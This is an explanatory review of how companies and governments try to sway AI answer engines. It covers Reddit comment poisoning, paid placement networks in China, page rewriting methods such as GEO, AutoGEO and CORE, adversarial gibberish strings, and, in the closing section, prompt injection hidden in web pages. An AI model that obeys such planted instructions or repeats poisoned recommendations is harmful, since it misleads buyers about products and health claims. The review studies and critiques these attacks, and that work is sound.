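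Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised the overall rates to between 33% and 46%. Rates also varied by topic. When the search returned the altered page, a fake roadside assistance service appeared in 67% of Co-STORM's reports and 100% of STORM's, but a fake cryptocurrency appeared in only 30% and 0%. These figures are rough because each topic had few runs. In the weight-loss supplement topic, the chosen page never reached any agent, probably because health authorities and similar sources filled the results.

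The main test makes the attack easier in one respect, because a real comment at the bottom of a long Reddit thread may never appear in the snippet. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave the agents whole threads with a passage of about 130 words at the end. The agents still named the fake item in their reports in 18% to 31% of all runs, although the passage was at most 4% of the text they retrieved.

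The results are harder to apply to commercial products. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and current models may judge a stray recommendation better. The researchers couldn't test commercial agents without posting false content online, so they only counted what those agents cited. User-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent. A Reddit comment therefore seems much more likely to reach a Gemini report than an OpenAI one.

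The simulation also doesn't test whether a comment would get past Reddit's moderators, which Liu and colleagues found difficult. Companies are still trying to post there. In May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, saying that companies were using the forum to influence AI search, according to Koebler's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026). Reddit is also using its own AI to find such marketing, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026).

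*ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT searched a single Reddit forum, going back ten years, and took six of the answer's eight citations from it.

After moderators reported these campaigns, Zhang and colleagues ran Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from supplement forums. A simulated recommendation for a compound that doesn't exist reached the agent in 21.5% of runs and ended up in 10% of the reports. That is lower than in the main test, partly because the questions were more varied, but it is still worrying.

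### Why questions with few sources are the easiest to capture

Suppose an engine passes ten pages to the model. If 200 pages discuss the best cordless drill, a new post has to outrank at least 191 of them to be included. Now suppose the drill maker invents a name for its clutch, "TorqueLock", and someone asks whether TorqueLock prevents wrist injuries. The maker's own page may be the only one that mentions the term, so the engine includes it almost automatically. No other page then contradicts it, and the model's training data probably contained nothing about TorqueLock.

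The evidence mostly fits this explanation. Eight engines cited the invented concept, but only three cited the posts on programmers, a subject with plenty of existing coverage. Germain's contest had no rivals on the first day, but when Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published an article claiming a hot dog title of her own, the AI answer still named Germain. He told Scientific American this was probably because his BBC report and several blog posts had repeated his story by then, even though the BBC report said it was false.

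The invented keyboard is harder to explain, because only three engines cited it even though it was just as new as the concept. Some of the questions about it asked for comparisons and buying advice, and there are many pages about real keyboards. Citation seems to depend on how many sources can answer the question, whether or not the product is new. Liu and colleagues warn that they can't isolate the cause because their topics differed in several ways at once.

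This weakens the companies' objection that nobody asks about hot dogs. Few people ask any one obscure question, but a buyer who has heard of TorqueLock from an advertisement will ask about it. Engines also turn broad questions into narrower searches, some of which may have few good results even when the original question has many.

There can also be many pages on a question but few from independent sources. Germain found that answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies selling gold retirement accounts drew on press releases from the companies they recommended. Another answer repeated a cannabis company's false claim that its gummies had no side effects. Answers about established facts are harder to sway. An engine asked about Plato's main ideas will find very many sources that agree, so one more page is unlikely to change the answer.

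Popular commercial questions with many independent reviews, such as the one about the best drill, are the hardest to judge. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a sentence on the right existing page could get a product mentioned in the answer, but those results come only from simulation. Liu and colleagues think that such topics may require more posts, older accounts or more engagement from other users. They excluded health, finance and politics from their live tests to avoid harming anyone, so their success rates may not apply to those subjects, where a false answer would do the most damage.

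## Paid networks that publish for AI assistants

Many companies that want to appear in AI answers pay a GEO vendor to write articles recommending them and post the articles through accounts the vendor controls. Each article is a placement, a paid promotion presented as ordinary content. An answer engine that retrieves the article may repeat its recommendation to a buyer who doesn't know the client paid for it.

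The vendor that Liu and colleagues paid $14 worked this way, but that was a single sale. The best evidence of a large-scale trade comes from China, where the state broadcaster filmed vendors at work and researchers traced thousands of accounts.

### What the client pays for

On March 15, 2026, China Central Television (CCTV) covered GEO vendors in its annual consumer-rights broadcast. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* carries CCTV's account. An industry insider bought software called the Liqing GEO Optimization System from an online shop and invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". The software wrote more than ten articles about the wristband, with fake user feedback and ratings, and posted two of them. Two hours later, the insider asked an AI model about the Apollo-9. The model used one of those articles as its source,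 repeated the claims, and recommended the wristband for older users.

This resembles the hot dog article, because the question named something that only one source described. For a harder test, the insider posted 11 articles over three days, most of them "expert reviews", and asked for a smart health wristband without naming the Apollo-9. Two models ranked it near the top, even though they had plenty of real wristbands to recommend. The success rate is unknown because CCTV didn't name the models or say how many it tried. A day later, some users still got the fake recommendation, though most chatbots had corrected their answers, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026).

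China Media Project (2026) reports that three-month packages cost from 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One vendor told CCTV it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a client into the top three on any platform. The man who runs the Liqing software said he could also smear a client's competitors. A GEO executive told Caixin Global (2026) that listed companies meet with vendors before earnings releases and pay roughly 50,000 yuan a quarter. In return, vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI about the earnings will see the company's preferred version.

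These are sales pitches, and estimates of the market's size are not much more reliable. The Star cites a figure of $5.1 billion for China's GEO industry in 2025. Caixin Global cites a forecast that the GEO market will grow 33% a year to $7.3 billion by 2031, which implies only about $1.3 billion in 2025.

### Tracing a network from two purchased articles

A paid placement looks like any other article, and the accounts that publish placements don't reveal that they work together. To find such accounts, *GEOHunter*, a study from UCLA and Georgia Tech, ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial vendor. The articles appeared on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, and on 360kuai, a news platform. This identified two accounts that took money for placements.

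The researchers found the other accounts by searching for client names, since a placement is useless to a client it doesn't name. If one of the two accounts had also praised a little-known cordless drill, for example, a search for the drill would turn up other accounts that praised it, and their articles would name more clients to search for. The researchers repeated this on Bilibili, 360kuai and Baijiahao until they found few new accounts.

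Honest accounts sometimes mention these brands too. The researchers therefore counted an account as part of the network only if it had published since the start of 2025 and met at least one of three conditions:

- It posted about two or more of the clients.
- It shared a title, or a very similar one, with another account posting about the same client.
- It posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts that did the same.

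The rule accepted 3,755 of the 11,680 accounts that the searches found. The researchers collected the articles of 2,016 of them, excluded 31 genuine news outlets, and analyzed the remaining 1,985.

To check the rule, one person read the article lists of 72 Bilibili accounts and judged that 65 belonged to the network and seven didn't. The rule accepted 60 of the 65 and five of the seven, so its precision (the share of accepted accounts that belonged to the network) was 92%. That is only slightly better than the 90% it would have had by accepting all 72 accounts. Seven accounts outside the network are too few to estimate a false positive rate.

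The count of 466,357 placements is also an estimate. Only 11% name an identified client in the title. The researchers labeled the rest using the title's format, a text classifier, or the account's history. A human checker agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles, but the reported agreement score implies that chance alone would produce about 77% agreement.

The study probably also missed some accounts. The researchers estimate that they found about 66% of the Bilibili accounts their method could reach. They also can't tell who operates the accounts, so the "network" could be several vendors that share clients and distributors.

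### Ranked lists with few readers

Earlier studies of Chinese search spam found mostly gambling, counterfeit goods and unlicensed pharmacies, whereas this network promotes ordinary products and services. Among placements for lesser-known clients, consumer goods made up 36%, health products 17%, financial services 14%, and beauty and education 13% each. Some of these placements could still do harm, since the clients include private hospitals, lenders and a stock-advice firm.

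The typical placement is now a listicle, an article that ranks or compares products and puts the client first. Its title might be a question about which brand of liver-support tablets is best. On the main Bilibili accounts, listicles grew from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025. New accounts caused most of this growth, while the median share among established accounts rose only from 7% to 10%. Of the listicles posted in 2026, 63% had "top ten" or a similar ranking in the title, and 51% had the year, which makes an article look current.

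The shift came as Chinese AI engines were adding web search, so vendors were probably writing for those engines. But the same titles would also suit an ordinary search engine, so the timing doesn't prove it.

The median network account on Bilibili has nine followers, compared with 913 for the genuine news outlets there. One account with a news-style name had published 915 articles for 44 clients and had three followers, yet the answer engine Metaso cited it in response to a question about private hospitals. Most of the Bilibili accounts existed only to advertise, and 68% published a placement as their first article. On Baijiahao, by contrast, the median network account has thousands of followers.

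The evidence of coordination is strongest on Bilibili. In 61.5% of the weeks when an account posted about the median client, another account did too. When the researchers shifted each account's posting weeks at random, the figure fell to 29.4%. Posting at the same time was also one of the criteria for including an account in the network, so the comparison is partly circular. But the pattern remained when the researchers removed accounts that had qualified only on that criterion. It was weaker on Baijiahao, and on 360kuai no individual client's result was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

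Copying between platforms is harder to explain innocently. The researchers found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that shared at least five titles, and the median delay between an original and its copy was 32 minutes.

In a campaign for one bicycle brand, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements naming the brand between June 2024 and September 2026. Many of them described a supposedly traditional ranking of "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers, with the client as king.

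### How much of it reaches the answers

In October 2026 the researchers put nine buyer questions to nine engines, usually three times each, and tried to trace every page the engines cited. They counted network pages in three ways. Under the strictest definition, 4.5% of 1,580 pages were written by a network account. Including copies on other sites raised the share to 7.2%. Also including any page that names the client raised it to 20%, but this count includes genuine reviews and news.

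A separate test covered 14 clients with long campaigns. The researchers asked one question about each client's product category and compared how often the answers named the client with how often they named a leading brand outside the network.

| Engine | Cited pages, strict definition | Cited pages, broadest definition | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leading brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
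| Wenxin | 18% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 25% | not scored | not scored |
| Gemini | 2% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao | 0% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Most of the pages that met the strict definition came from Wenxin's citations, and without Wenxin the strict share falls from 4.5% to roughly 1%. Wenxin took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, its owner's platform. Engines cited 13 of the 62 network accounts on Baijiahao that had written for the clients in question, but only 4 of the 391 on Bilibili. Engines therefore never directly cited most of the accounts with nine followers, though they sometimes cited copies of those accounts' articles on other sites.

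These shares don't apply to AI answers in general, because the researchers chose categories in which the network was active and based the wording of their questions on its titles. They also used 2024 models for ChatGPT, and they couldn't test Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, because it blocks access from abroad. Doubao was among the engines that most readily repeated made-up details in Liu and colleagues' tests, so leaving it out may understate the network's reach in China.

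### Do the placements cause the recommendations?

Across eight engines, 52% of answers named the client and 68% named the leading brand. The paid campaigns may not be why the clients appeared so often, because nobody measured how often the engines named them beforehand, and some have independent coverage that could explain the result. With only 14 questions, the gap between clients and leaders isn't statistically significant.

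Answers named the client at least 79% of the time in five categories, including exam preparation, and at most 17% of the time in four, including cat food. Clients with more placements in the previous year weren't named more often, which suggests that placements weren't the main reason clients appeared in answers. A second test with 40 other clients also found no relationship.

Placements may still be useful. All these clients had published something, so the tests compare more placements with fewer, not with none. If the first few placements produce most of the effect, later ones would add little. Liu and colleagues' posts on Sohu showed this pattern of diminishing returns.

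Comparing engines on the nine original questions gives mixed evidence. Wenxin cited the network most and named the client in 74% of answers, against 52% for the leading brand. ChatGPT named the client in 26% of answers, although none of its cited pages came from a network account or matched a network article. At least some of those mentions must have another source, such as independent coverage or the model's memory. In the test with 14 clients, Wenxin's advantage disappeared, and it named the leaders far more often.

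The bicycle ranking is easier to trace than a brand name because the phrase is unusual. Wenxin repeated it in two of three runs, and Gemini repeated it from a network article on Bilibili. Google AI Overviews instead named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. The researchers still can't establish which page supplied the claim to Wenxin, because Wenxin cited both a network article and a page on a car website, and the two pages share a long passage.

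Bad publicity was also hard to hide. The network had published articles defending the stock-advice firm, but 19 of 25 answers about whether the firm was reliable mentioned its regulatory penalty. However, 21 of 25 answers about which GEO vendor is best named at least one vendor that the network advertises.

Researchers could settle whether paid placements cause more recommendations by buying placements for a random half of a group of similar small companies, then comparing how often engines name each half before and after. Until someone does this, *GEOHunter* is good evidence that paid articles reach AI answers but weak evidence of how many recommendations they change. The vendors' guarantees look exaggerated whatever the experiment would show.

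### What changed after the broadcast

CCTV's demonstration had used fake rankings, and the network later used rankings less often. Titles with a ranking fell from 50% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. Some of the fall may have come before CCTV's March broadcast, and the median established account changed little. The number of accounts publishing placements each month didn't fall.

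The bicycle campaign published rankings until the end of August. From the first days of September, 71 of its 80 later placements took other forms. Many were supposed corrections, which warned that rankings or AI answers were misleading and then explained the client's "real" standing. Most of the accounts that posted these corrections had posted rankings for the same client in August. The switch coincided with a Chinese regulator's bulletin against GEO marketing, but the researchers can't connect the two. The client may have asked for something new. Whatever the cause, the speed of the change suggests that a filter trained on one month's titles would soon be out of date.

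### Reddit and other cases outside China

Unlike the Chinese accounts on Bilibili, the peptide sellers on r/biohackers needed an audience, because Reddit's users vote and comment on what they see. Koebler reported their campaign in June 2026, and PPC Land (2026) includes a moderator's description of the method. An account posts a vague question that everyone has an opinion on, such as whether vitamin D is worth the hype. Real replies make the thread more prominent, and brands then insert mentions of their products where a model is likely to pick them up.

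Agencies prepare accounts for this work by first posting on unrelated topics, and some pay real people to post. One firm, RedRover, advertises "an army of agents" that publishes blog content and Reddit posts. The moderators have banned new posts on these subjects but still allow weekly threads, and the engines can still read older threads. The moderators worry about punishing honest users because they now rely largely on spotting patterns by eye. Their description of the tactics is credible, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT or Google recommended any peptide as a result. The risks are greater than with bicycles because many of these compounds have had no human trials and some of the forum's users are teenagers.

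Governments buy similar services. Israel hired the US firm Clock Tower X under a contract initially worth $6 million, according to Responsible Statecraft. Most of the work was media for young audiences, but the contract also called for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The Quincy Institute (2026) puts the contract at $46.5 million and reports that most of the firm's websites average a few hundred visitors a month. One site casts doubt on the Israeli military's killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl. Brad Parscale, who runs the firm, confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he uses the sites to influence ChatGPT and Claude, and defended the work as transparent. The contract is on file with the US Justice Department, but someone reading a chatbot's answer wouldn't see the filing. Neither the contract's price nor the sites' small audience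 is evidence that they changed any answers.

Established publishers have also begun to sell advertisers a place in AI answers. *Marketing to the machines* (Purcell, 2026) cites a Press Gazette report that Time and Axios do this. Time's chief operating officer described a data product that the company doesn't publish on the web and that is "just marketing to the bots". Time's clients benefit from the reputation of a site that AI engines may already trust, while a vendor with thousands of unknown accounts has to rely on the reputation of the platforms it posts on.

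## Rewriting pages so that a model cites or recommends them

Rewriting its own pages is probably the cheapest way for a drill maker to influence an AI answer, because it already controls those pages and a language model can do the writing. Early studies reported large gains from wording alone. Later studies tested the same methods on more kinds of products, newer models and whole search systems, and many of the gains shrank or disappeared.

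### Nine ways to rewrite a page

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) began this research and named it in *GEO*. They had a language model rewrite web pages in nine ways and measured how much of an AI answer each page then supplied. Their benchmark, GEO-bench, has 10,000 questions, including real searches from Google and Bing, Oxford essay questions, debate topics and questions written by GPT-4. For each of the 1,000 questions used for testing, they took the top five Google results, rewrote one page, and gave all five to GPT-3.5, which wrote an answer with citations.

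To score a page, they counted the words in the sentences that cited it and gave earlier sentences more weight:

visibility of page c = Σ |s| × e^(−pos(s)/n) ÷ Σ |s|

The first sum runs over the sentences that cite page c, and the second over all the sentences in the answer. |s| is the number of words in sentence s, pos(s) is its position, and n is the number of sentences in the answer. If a sentence cites several pages, they share its words equally. The researchers then scaled the scores to add up to 100% for each answer.

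Suppose an answer about drills has four sentences of 20 words, each citing a different page. A plain word count gives each page 25%. The formula gives 35% to the page cited in the first sentence and 17% to the page cited in the last. If the last two sentences both cite the drill maker's page instead, that page scores 38%, more than the page cited first. A page can therefore score well because the model wrote a lot about it, even if the answer recommends another product.

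With five pages per answer, the average page scores about 20%. The results were:

| Rewriting method | Visibility | Change from the original page |
|---|---|---|
| Original page | 19.3% | – |
| Add quotations | 27.2% | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
| Make the writing more fluent | 24.7% | +28% |
| Add references to sources | 24.6% | +27% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7% | +18% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0% | +14% |
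| Adopt an authoritative tone | 21.3% | +10% |
| Add unusual words | 20.5% | +6% |
| Add keywords from the question | 17.7% | −8% |

Keyword stuffing, which once worked well on search engines, made pages slightly less visible. Three of the four best methods added material to the page, but improving the writing alone did about as well as adding references. In tests of some of the methods on Perplexity, quotations raised visibility from 24.1% to 29.1% and statistics raised it to 26.2%, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 21.9%.

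The statistics added in the experiment may not have been true. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reused the method, reports that the method's instructions call for compelling statistics and permit hypothetical data. In one of the original examples, the model inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" into a page about robots and jobs, and the page's visibility rose by 66%. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3.5 favored pages with figures, but not how much a publisher would gain by adding only figures it can support.

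Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once. Adding references then more than doubled the visibility of pages that Google had ranked fifth and cut the visibility of first-ranked pages by 30%. The researchers see this as a chance for small publishers to compete with large ones, but it would equally help pages that deserved their low rank.

### Relevance and style

A page can supply many of the words in a model's answer without persuading the model. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested persuasion directly. They collected questions on which websites disagree, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They gave a model two passages at a time, one arguing for yes and one for no, and told it to answer from those passages alone. They ran each pair in both orders because order affects the outcome. A passage's win rate is the share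 of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

They then edited the passages that argued for yes. As a control, they added only the words "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Compared with the control, stylistic changes such as adding scientific references or sounding more objective made little difference or lowered the win rate. Making the passage more relevant to the question worked much better, even when the only change was an opening sentence that said which question the text was about.

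This result need not contradict the earlier finding that references help, because the two studies measured different outcomes. A model can draw heavily on a page with many references and still give the answer that another page supports. For the drill maker, the practical lesson from Wan and colleagues is to state the buyer's question and answer it plainly. This also helps human readers if the page really answers the question. The sentence added in the experiment contained no evidence, so the model was giving weight to a label.

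The models date from 2023, and choosing between two passages is much simpler than writing a product recommendation. Similarity between question and passage strongly predicted the win rate for every model except GPT-4, the strongest of the five, so newer models may rely on similarity less.

The study also found that when models rated how convincing a single passage was, their ratings had little to do with which passages won. A chatbot may therefore give bad advice on how to make a page more persuasive.

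### Nonsense that sells coffee machines

Text doesn't have to make sense to change a model's choice. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave Llama-2, an open model from Meta, descriptions of ten fictional coffee machines and asked it to recommend an affordable one. The model almost never recommended the $199 ColdBrew Master until they added a short, nonsensical string of characters to its description, which made it the top recommendation.

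To find the string, they started with a row of asterisks and used a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient. At each step, the method calculates which replacements for one piece of the string would make the model more likely to begin its list with the ColdBrew Master, and tries one of them. The product reached the top within 100 steps. The finished string included fragments such as "expect formatted XVI RETedly", but no claim about the coffee machine and no readable instruction to the model.

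The effect depended on the order of the products. When the researchers shuffled the list, the string improved the machine's rank in about 40% of 200 runs and made no difference in almost all the others. For a cheaper machine that usually ranked second, a string tuned on one order lowered its rank about as often as it raised it. Strings worked much more reliably when the researchers shuffled the list while searching for them.

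This method requires access to the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI don't publish, although strings tuned on one model sometimes work on others. The strings are also easy to spot in a product description because they are gibberish.

### Optimizers that learn from the engine

Automated optimizers avoid both drawbacks by writing readable text and using only the answers that an engine gives. AutoGEO, which Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, introduced, turns those answers into a set of writing rules. It works in five steps:

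1. Put a question to the engine with five candidate pages, and score each page's visibility in the answer with measures from Aggarwal and colleagues.
2. Take the two pages with the largest difference in visibility, and ask a language model to explain why the engine favored one of them.
3. Reduce the explanation to a few short observations.
4. Repeat this for thousands of questions, and merge the observations into a list of rules.
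5. Remove rules that are vague or that don't seem to reflect a real preference.

A language model then rewrites pages to follow the rules. Wu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to do the rewriting for less than 1% of the cost. They first had it imitate rewrites by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then rewarded it for raising a page's visibility, following the rules, and preserving the original's main points.

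They tested AutoGEO on engines built with small models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that it improved visibility by 36% on average. The rules differed by engine and subject, and worked best on the engine they were learned from. The explanations in the second step may be no more reliable than the models' ratings in Wan and colleagues' study, but this matters less because AutoGEO starts from what the engine actually did.

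CORE has the narrower goal of changing the order in which a model recommends products. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a seller can change only the text of its own listing. If a drill is last in a list of ten, CORE asks a language model to write an argument that it deserves first place, adds the argument to the drill's listing, and has the target model rank all ten drills. If the new ranking isn't close enough to the desired one, CORE revises the text and tries again.

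The added text is either a nonsense string like Kumar and Lakkaraju's, a comparison of the drill with its rivals, or a review in which a supposed buyer makes that comparison. By a standard measure of how natural text looks, the nonsense strings stood out clearly, while the reviews were close to ordinary product text.

Jin and colleagues tested CORE on 3,000 Amazon products in 15 categories, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. For each product, they collected the ten results of an Amazon search and tried to promote the last one. Without CORE, that product never reached the top five, because the models mostly kept the order of the search results. With CORE's most effective form of text, it reached first place 80.3% of the time and the top five 91.4% of the time.

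These rates are probably higher than a real seller could expect. CORE tuned its text with repeated feedback from the target model on known lists of competitors, and the success rates appear to come from those same lists. A real drill maker doesn't know the buyer's exact question or which nine other drills the engine will compare with its own.

### Real products and identical ones

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary rewriting helps at all, using most of Aggarwal and colleagues' methods and two of their own on about 1,900 questions. Three of the six subject areas covered product recommendations (retail goods, video games and books), and the other three covered questions about news, debates and general topics. They measured how many places earlier the answer cited a page after the rewrite, rather than counting words.

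Only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding a short summary at the top of the page produced the largest gain, moving retail products up by an average of 0.36 places. Of those products, 61% stayed where they were, 26% rose and 13% fell. Adding statistics, one of the best methods in 2023, moved pages on debate questions down by 0.8 places.

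The order in which the model received the pages mattered far more than rewriting them. Moving a retail product to the front of the list raised it by 2.77 places, almost eight times the gain from the best rewrite. Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional SEO remains essential. That seems right, but the figure is an upper limit on what SEO can achieve, because the researchers put the page first themselves, while a real company would have to earn that position in a search.

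Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict with the 2023 results to the choice of measure, since a model can write more about a page without citing it earlier, as the worked example above shows. They also argue that the position-adjusted scores from 2023 support their view. That is harder to accept because those scores rose well above the baseline. Different models and sets of pages may explain part of the difference between the results.

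The gains also shrank as more sellers adopted the same method. When an answer ranks ten drills, one can rise only if another falls. The first seller to add a summary gets a small advantage, but once all ten have added one, the average gain is close to zero.

Kong and colleagues ran nearly the opposite test in 2026, using products that differed little except in how they were described. They invented 80 brands in obscure categories and gave each brand six products with the same specifications and almost the same price. They left one product's description and reviews as generated from a template, and used five methods, including CORE, to rewrite the text for the other five, one method per product. They published the pages on a live website and asked three answer engines to read and rank them. They also gave the text directly to several other models. If wording had no effect, each version would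 rank first about 17% of the time.

| System | CORE version ranked first | Original version ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-6) | 76.3% | 2.5% |
| Grok (Expert mode) | 67.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Thinking | 66.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (text only) | 2.6% | 44.9% |

Wording can therefore still sway current models when they have little other information. That lack of information probably explains much of the difference from Puerto and colleagues' result. Real drills differ in torque, weight and price, so wording has less influence on the ranking. The template text may also have been unusually dull and easy to improve on. Surprisingly, Claude favored the original text. The reason is unclear, and Claude with web search might behave differently.

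CORE had some advantages in this comparison. It was the only method that received extra feedback from ChatGPT before the test, and several of the researchers had developed it. Link order also mattered. At equal prices, CORE won 94% of ChatGPT's rankings when its link came first and 74% when it came last. On Gemini, it won 83% with shuffled links but only 24% and 29% in two fixed orders, one with CORE first and one with CORE last. CORE's position can't explain a gap that large, so its success on Gemini looks fragile.

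### Does the page still reach the model?

The live test was also limited because the researchers gave the engines the links. None of the experiments described so far required an engine to find the rewritten page by searching. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes comparing GEO methods on a fixed set of retrieved pages as standard practice.

For *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a complete engine to test what this leaves out. It searches a collection of 171,003 web pages, passes the top 100 results to a reranker, and gives the best ten to GPT-5-mini, which writes the answer. For each of 2,700 questions, the researchers picked one of those ten pages at random and had a model rewrite it without seeing the question. They then put the rewritten page back into the collection and ran the search again.

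The study applied ten rewriting methods, including AutoGEO, separately to the main text and to what it calls structural information (the title, the summary for search engines, the headings and the machine-readable markup). The last column below is the share of pages cited divided by the share that reached the model.

| What changed | In the top 20 search results | Reached the model | Cited | Cited, if it reached the model |
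|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Main text, average of ten methods | 53% | 84% | 47% | 56% |
| Main text, AutoGEO alone | 37% | 58% | 39% | 67% |
| Structural information, average | 71% | 83% | 52% | 63% |
| Both, average | 67% | 75% | 48% | 64% |

AutoGEO shows why gains shrink in a full search system. When its rewritten pages reached the model, they were cited 67% of the time, compared with 50% for the original pages. A test with fixed pages would show an improvement of about a third. But only 58% of the rewritten pages still reached the model, so the engine cited 39% of them overall (0.58 × 0.67), less often than before. At these rates, about 75% of the rewritten pages would have to reach the model to match the original 50%. Even the 67% may overstate the benefit of rewriting, since the pages that dropped out were probably less relevant and less likely to be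 cited anyway.

The pages dropped out for several reasons. The search stage used BM25, which matches the query's words against each page and adjusts for the page's length. One rewrite replaced "eating" with "alimentary routines", which few people would search for. AutoGEO made pages much longer, so the words that matched the query became a smaller part of the text. The reranker favored pages that answered the question early and penalized those that added side topics. The model read only ten pages, so even a small drop in rank could exclude a page. In 5.8% of cases, a page slipped from tenth place to eleventh.

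The test probably overstates the losses on commercial engines, which are unlikely to rely on matching words alone. When Kim and colleagues used a search method that compares meanings, the share of AutoGEO's pages in the top 20 fell only from 68% to 66%. The test also started with pages that had already reached the model, so it could count pages that dropped out but not pages that a rewrite might have brought in from eleventh place or below. AutoGEO may also have done worse if its rules came from a different engine, since Wu and colleagues found that rules worked best on the engine they came from.

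The broader result agrees with what Chen and Koudas found on live engines. Putting names, numbers and key terms into titles and headings helped pages in the search, while the model took most of its citations from the main text. Kim and colleagues used these findings to build a method that raised the citation rate from 50% to 58%. The gain is useful but much smaller than the headline figures for earlier methods, and nobody has yet confirmed it on a commercial engine.

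The exception was shopping questions, where all ten methods lowered the citation rate, possibly because product pages already suit the casual way people ask for recommendations. A drill maker with a clear, factual product page may do better not to rewrite it.

### Helpful rewriting and manipulation

Some popular rewriting methods change the facts, which makes them harder to defend. Kong and colleagues used an automated checker to compare the numbers in their rewritten descriptions with the product specifications. It flagged all 80 descriptions that had been rewritten to add statistics, for claims such as an "18% improvement in heat retention" that the specifications didn't support. It flagged only six of the 320 descriptions from the other methods. The majority verdict of human reviewers matched the checker's on all 50 descriptions they reviewed.

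CORE's reviews are less obviously false because they don't change the drill's torque or weight, but they describe a purchase that nobody made. The researchers' own summary, University of Illinois' *CORE Explained*, lists this as "review-style supporting evidence", but on a real shopping site it would be a fake review. In Kong and colleagues' test, the methods also rewrote customer reviews while keeping the reviewers' names and ratings. The customers were fictional, so this harmed nobody, but a real seller who did it would be attributing its own words to its customers. A check of product specifications alone would miss both problems.

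Accurate text in the seller's own voice is harder to judge. Wu and colleagues call AutoGEO cooperative because the engine's answers stayed as good as before on measures such as relevance, clarity and faithfulness to the sources. Maintaining answer quality is a sensible requirement, but an answer can do well on these measures and still recommend the wrong product.

A stricter standard is whether the rewrite helps the model choose the product that suits the buyer. Moving the battery life to the top of a page meets this standard if buyers ask about battery life. Kumar and Lakkaraju's string fails it, because it promoted a $199 machine to someone who had asked for an affordable one. Fluent sales talk that would lift any product equally falls in between, because it misleads nobody about the facts but makes the ranking depend less on the products and more on which seller hired the better writer.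 A sentence like "Light enough for overhead work" meets the standard if the drill weighs less than its rivals, but helps only the seller if they all weigh the same.

Most of these studies record whether the promoted page moved up, and that result can't distinguish the two cases. Researchers could instead take pairs of products in which one clearly suits the buyer better, rewrite both with the same method, and check whether the model then picks the better one more often or less often.

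## Instructions hidden in pages and links

A drill maker can try prompt injection instead of making its drill sound better. It adds a sentence, usually hidden from human visitors, to its product page that tells the AI to recommend the drill. Some authors have also tried this in scientific papers to get favorable reviews from AI reviewers.

### Why a model can follow text it was only meant to read

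A language model receives its input as one long text. When someone asks an answer engine to recommend a drill, the engine combines its own instructions, the buyer's question and the retrieved pages into that text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to keep instructions separate from data, but training makes this only likely, not certain. Planted text sometimes imitates the boundary between parts, so that the web page seems to end and a new message from the engine's operator seems to begin.

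A model can still read text that a web page hides from people, because many systems first reduce the page to plain text, which keeps the words but discards the formatting that made them invisible. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, took 100 planted instructions from real websites and asked 13 models to summarize the pages. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of trials when they received plain text. The rate fell to 1.1% when they received the page's underlying code, probably because the code often shows that the text is hidden.

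### Two early experiments

*Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) showed that sellers could use this weakness to promote products. The researchers collected manufacturers' pages for eight products in each of 50 categories. They asked models to recommend products in order, then added text to the page of the product that usually came last. A second model wrote this text by proposing several versions, testing them on the target model, and revising the most successful ones.

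| Model | Average places gained | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.0 | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.0 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.1 | 76% |
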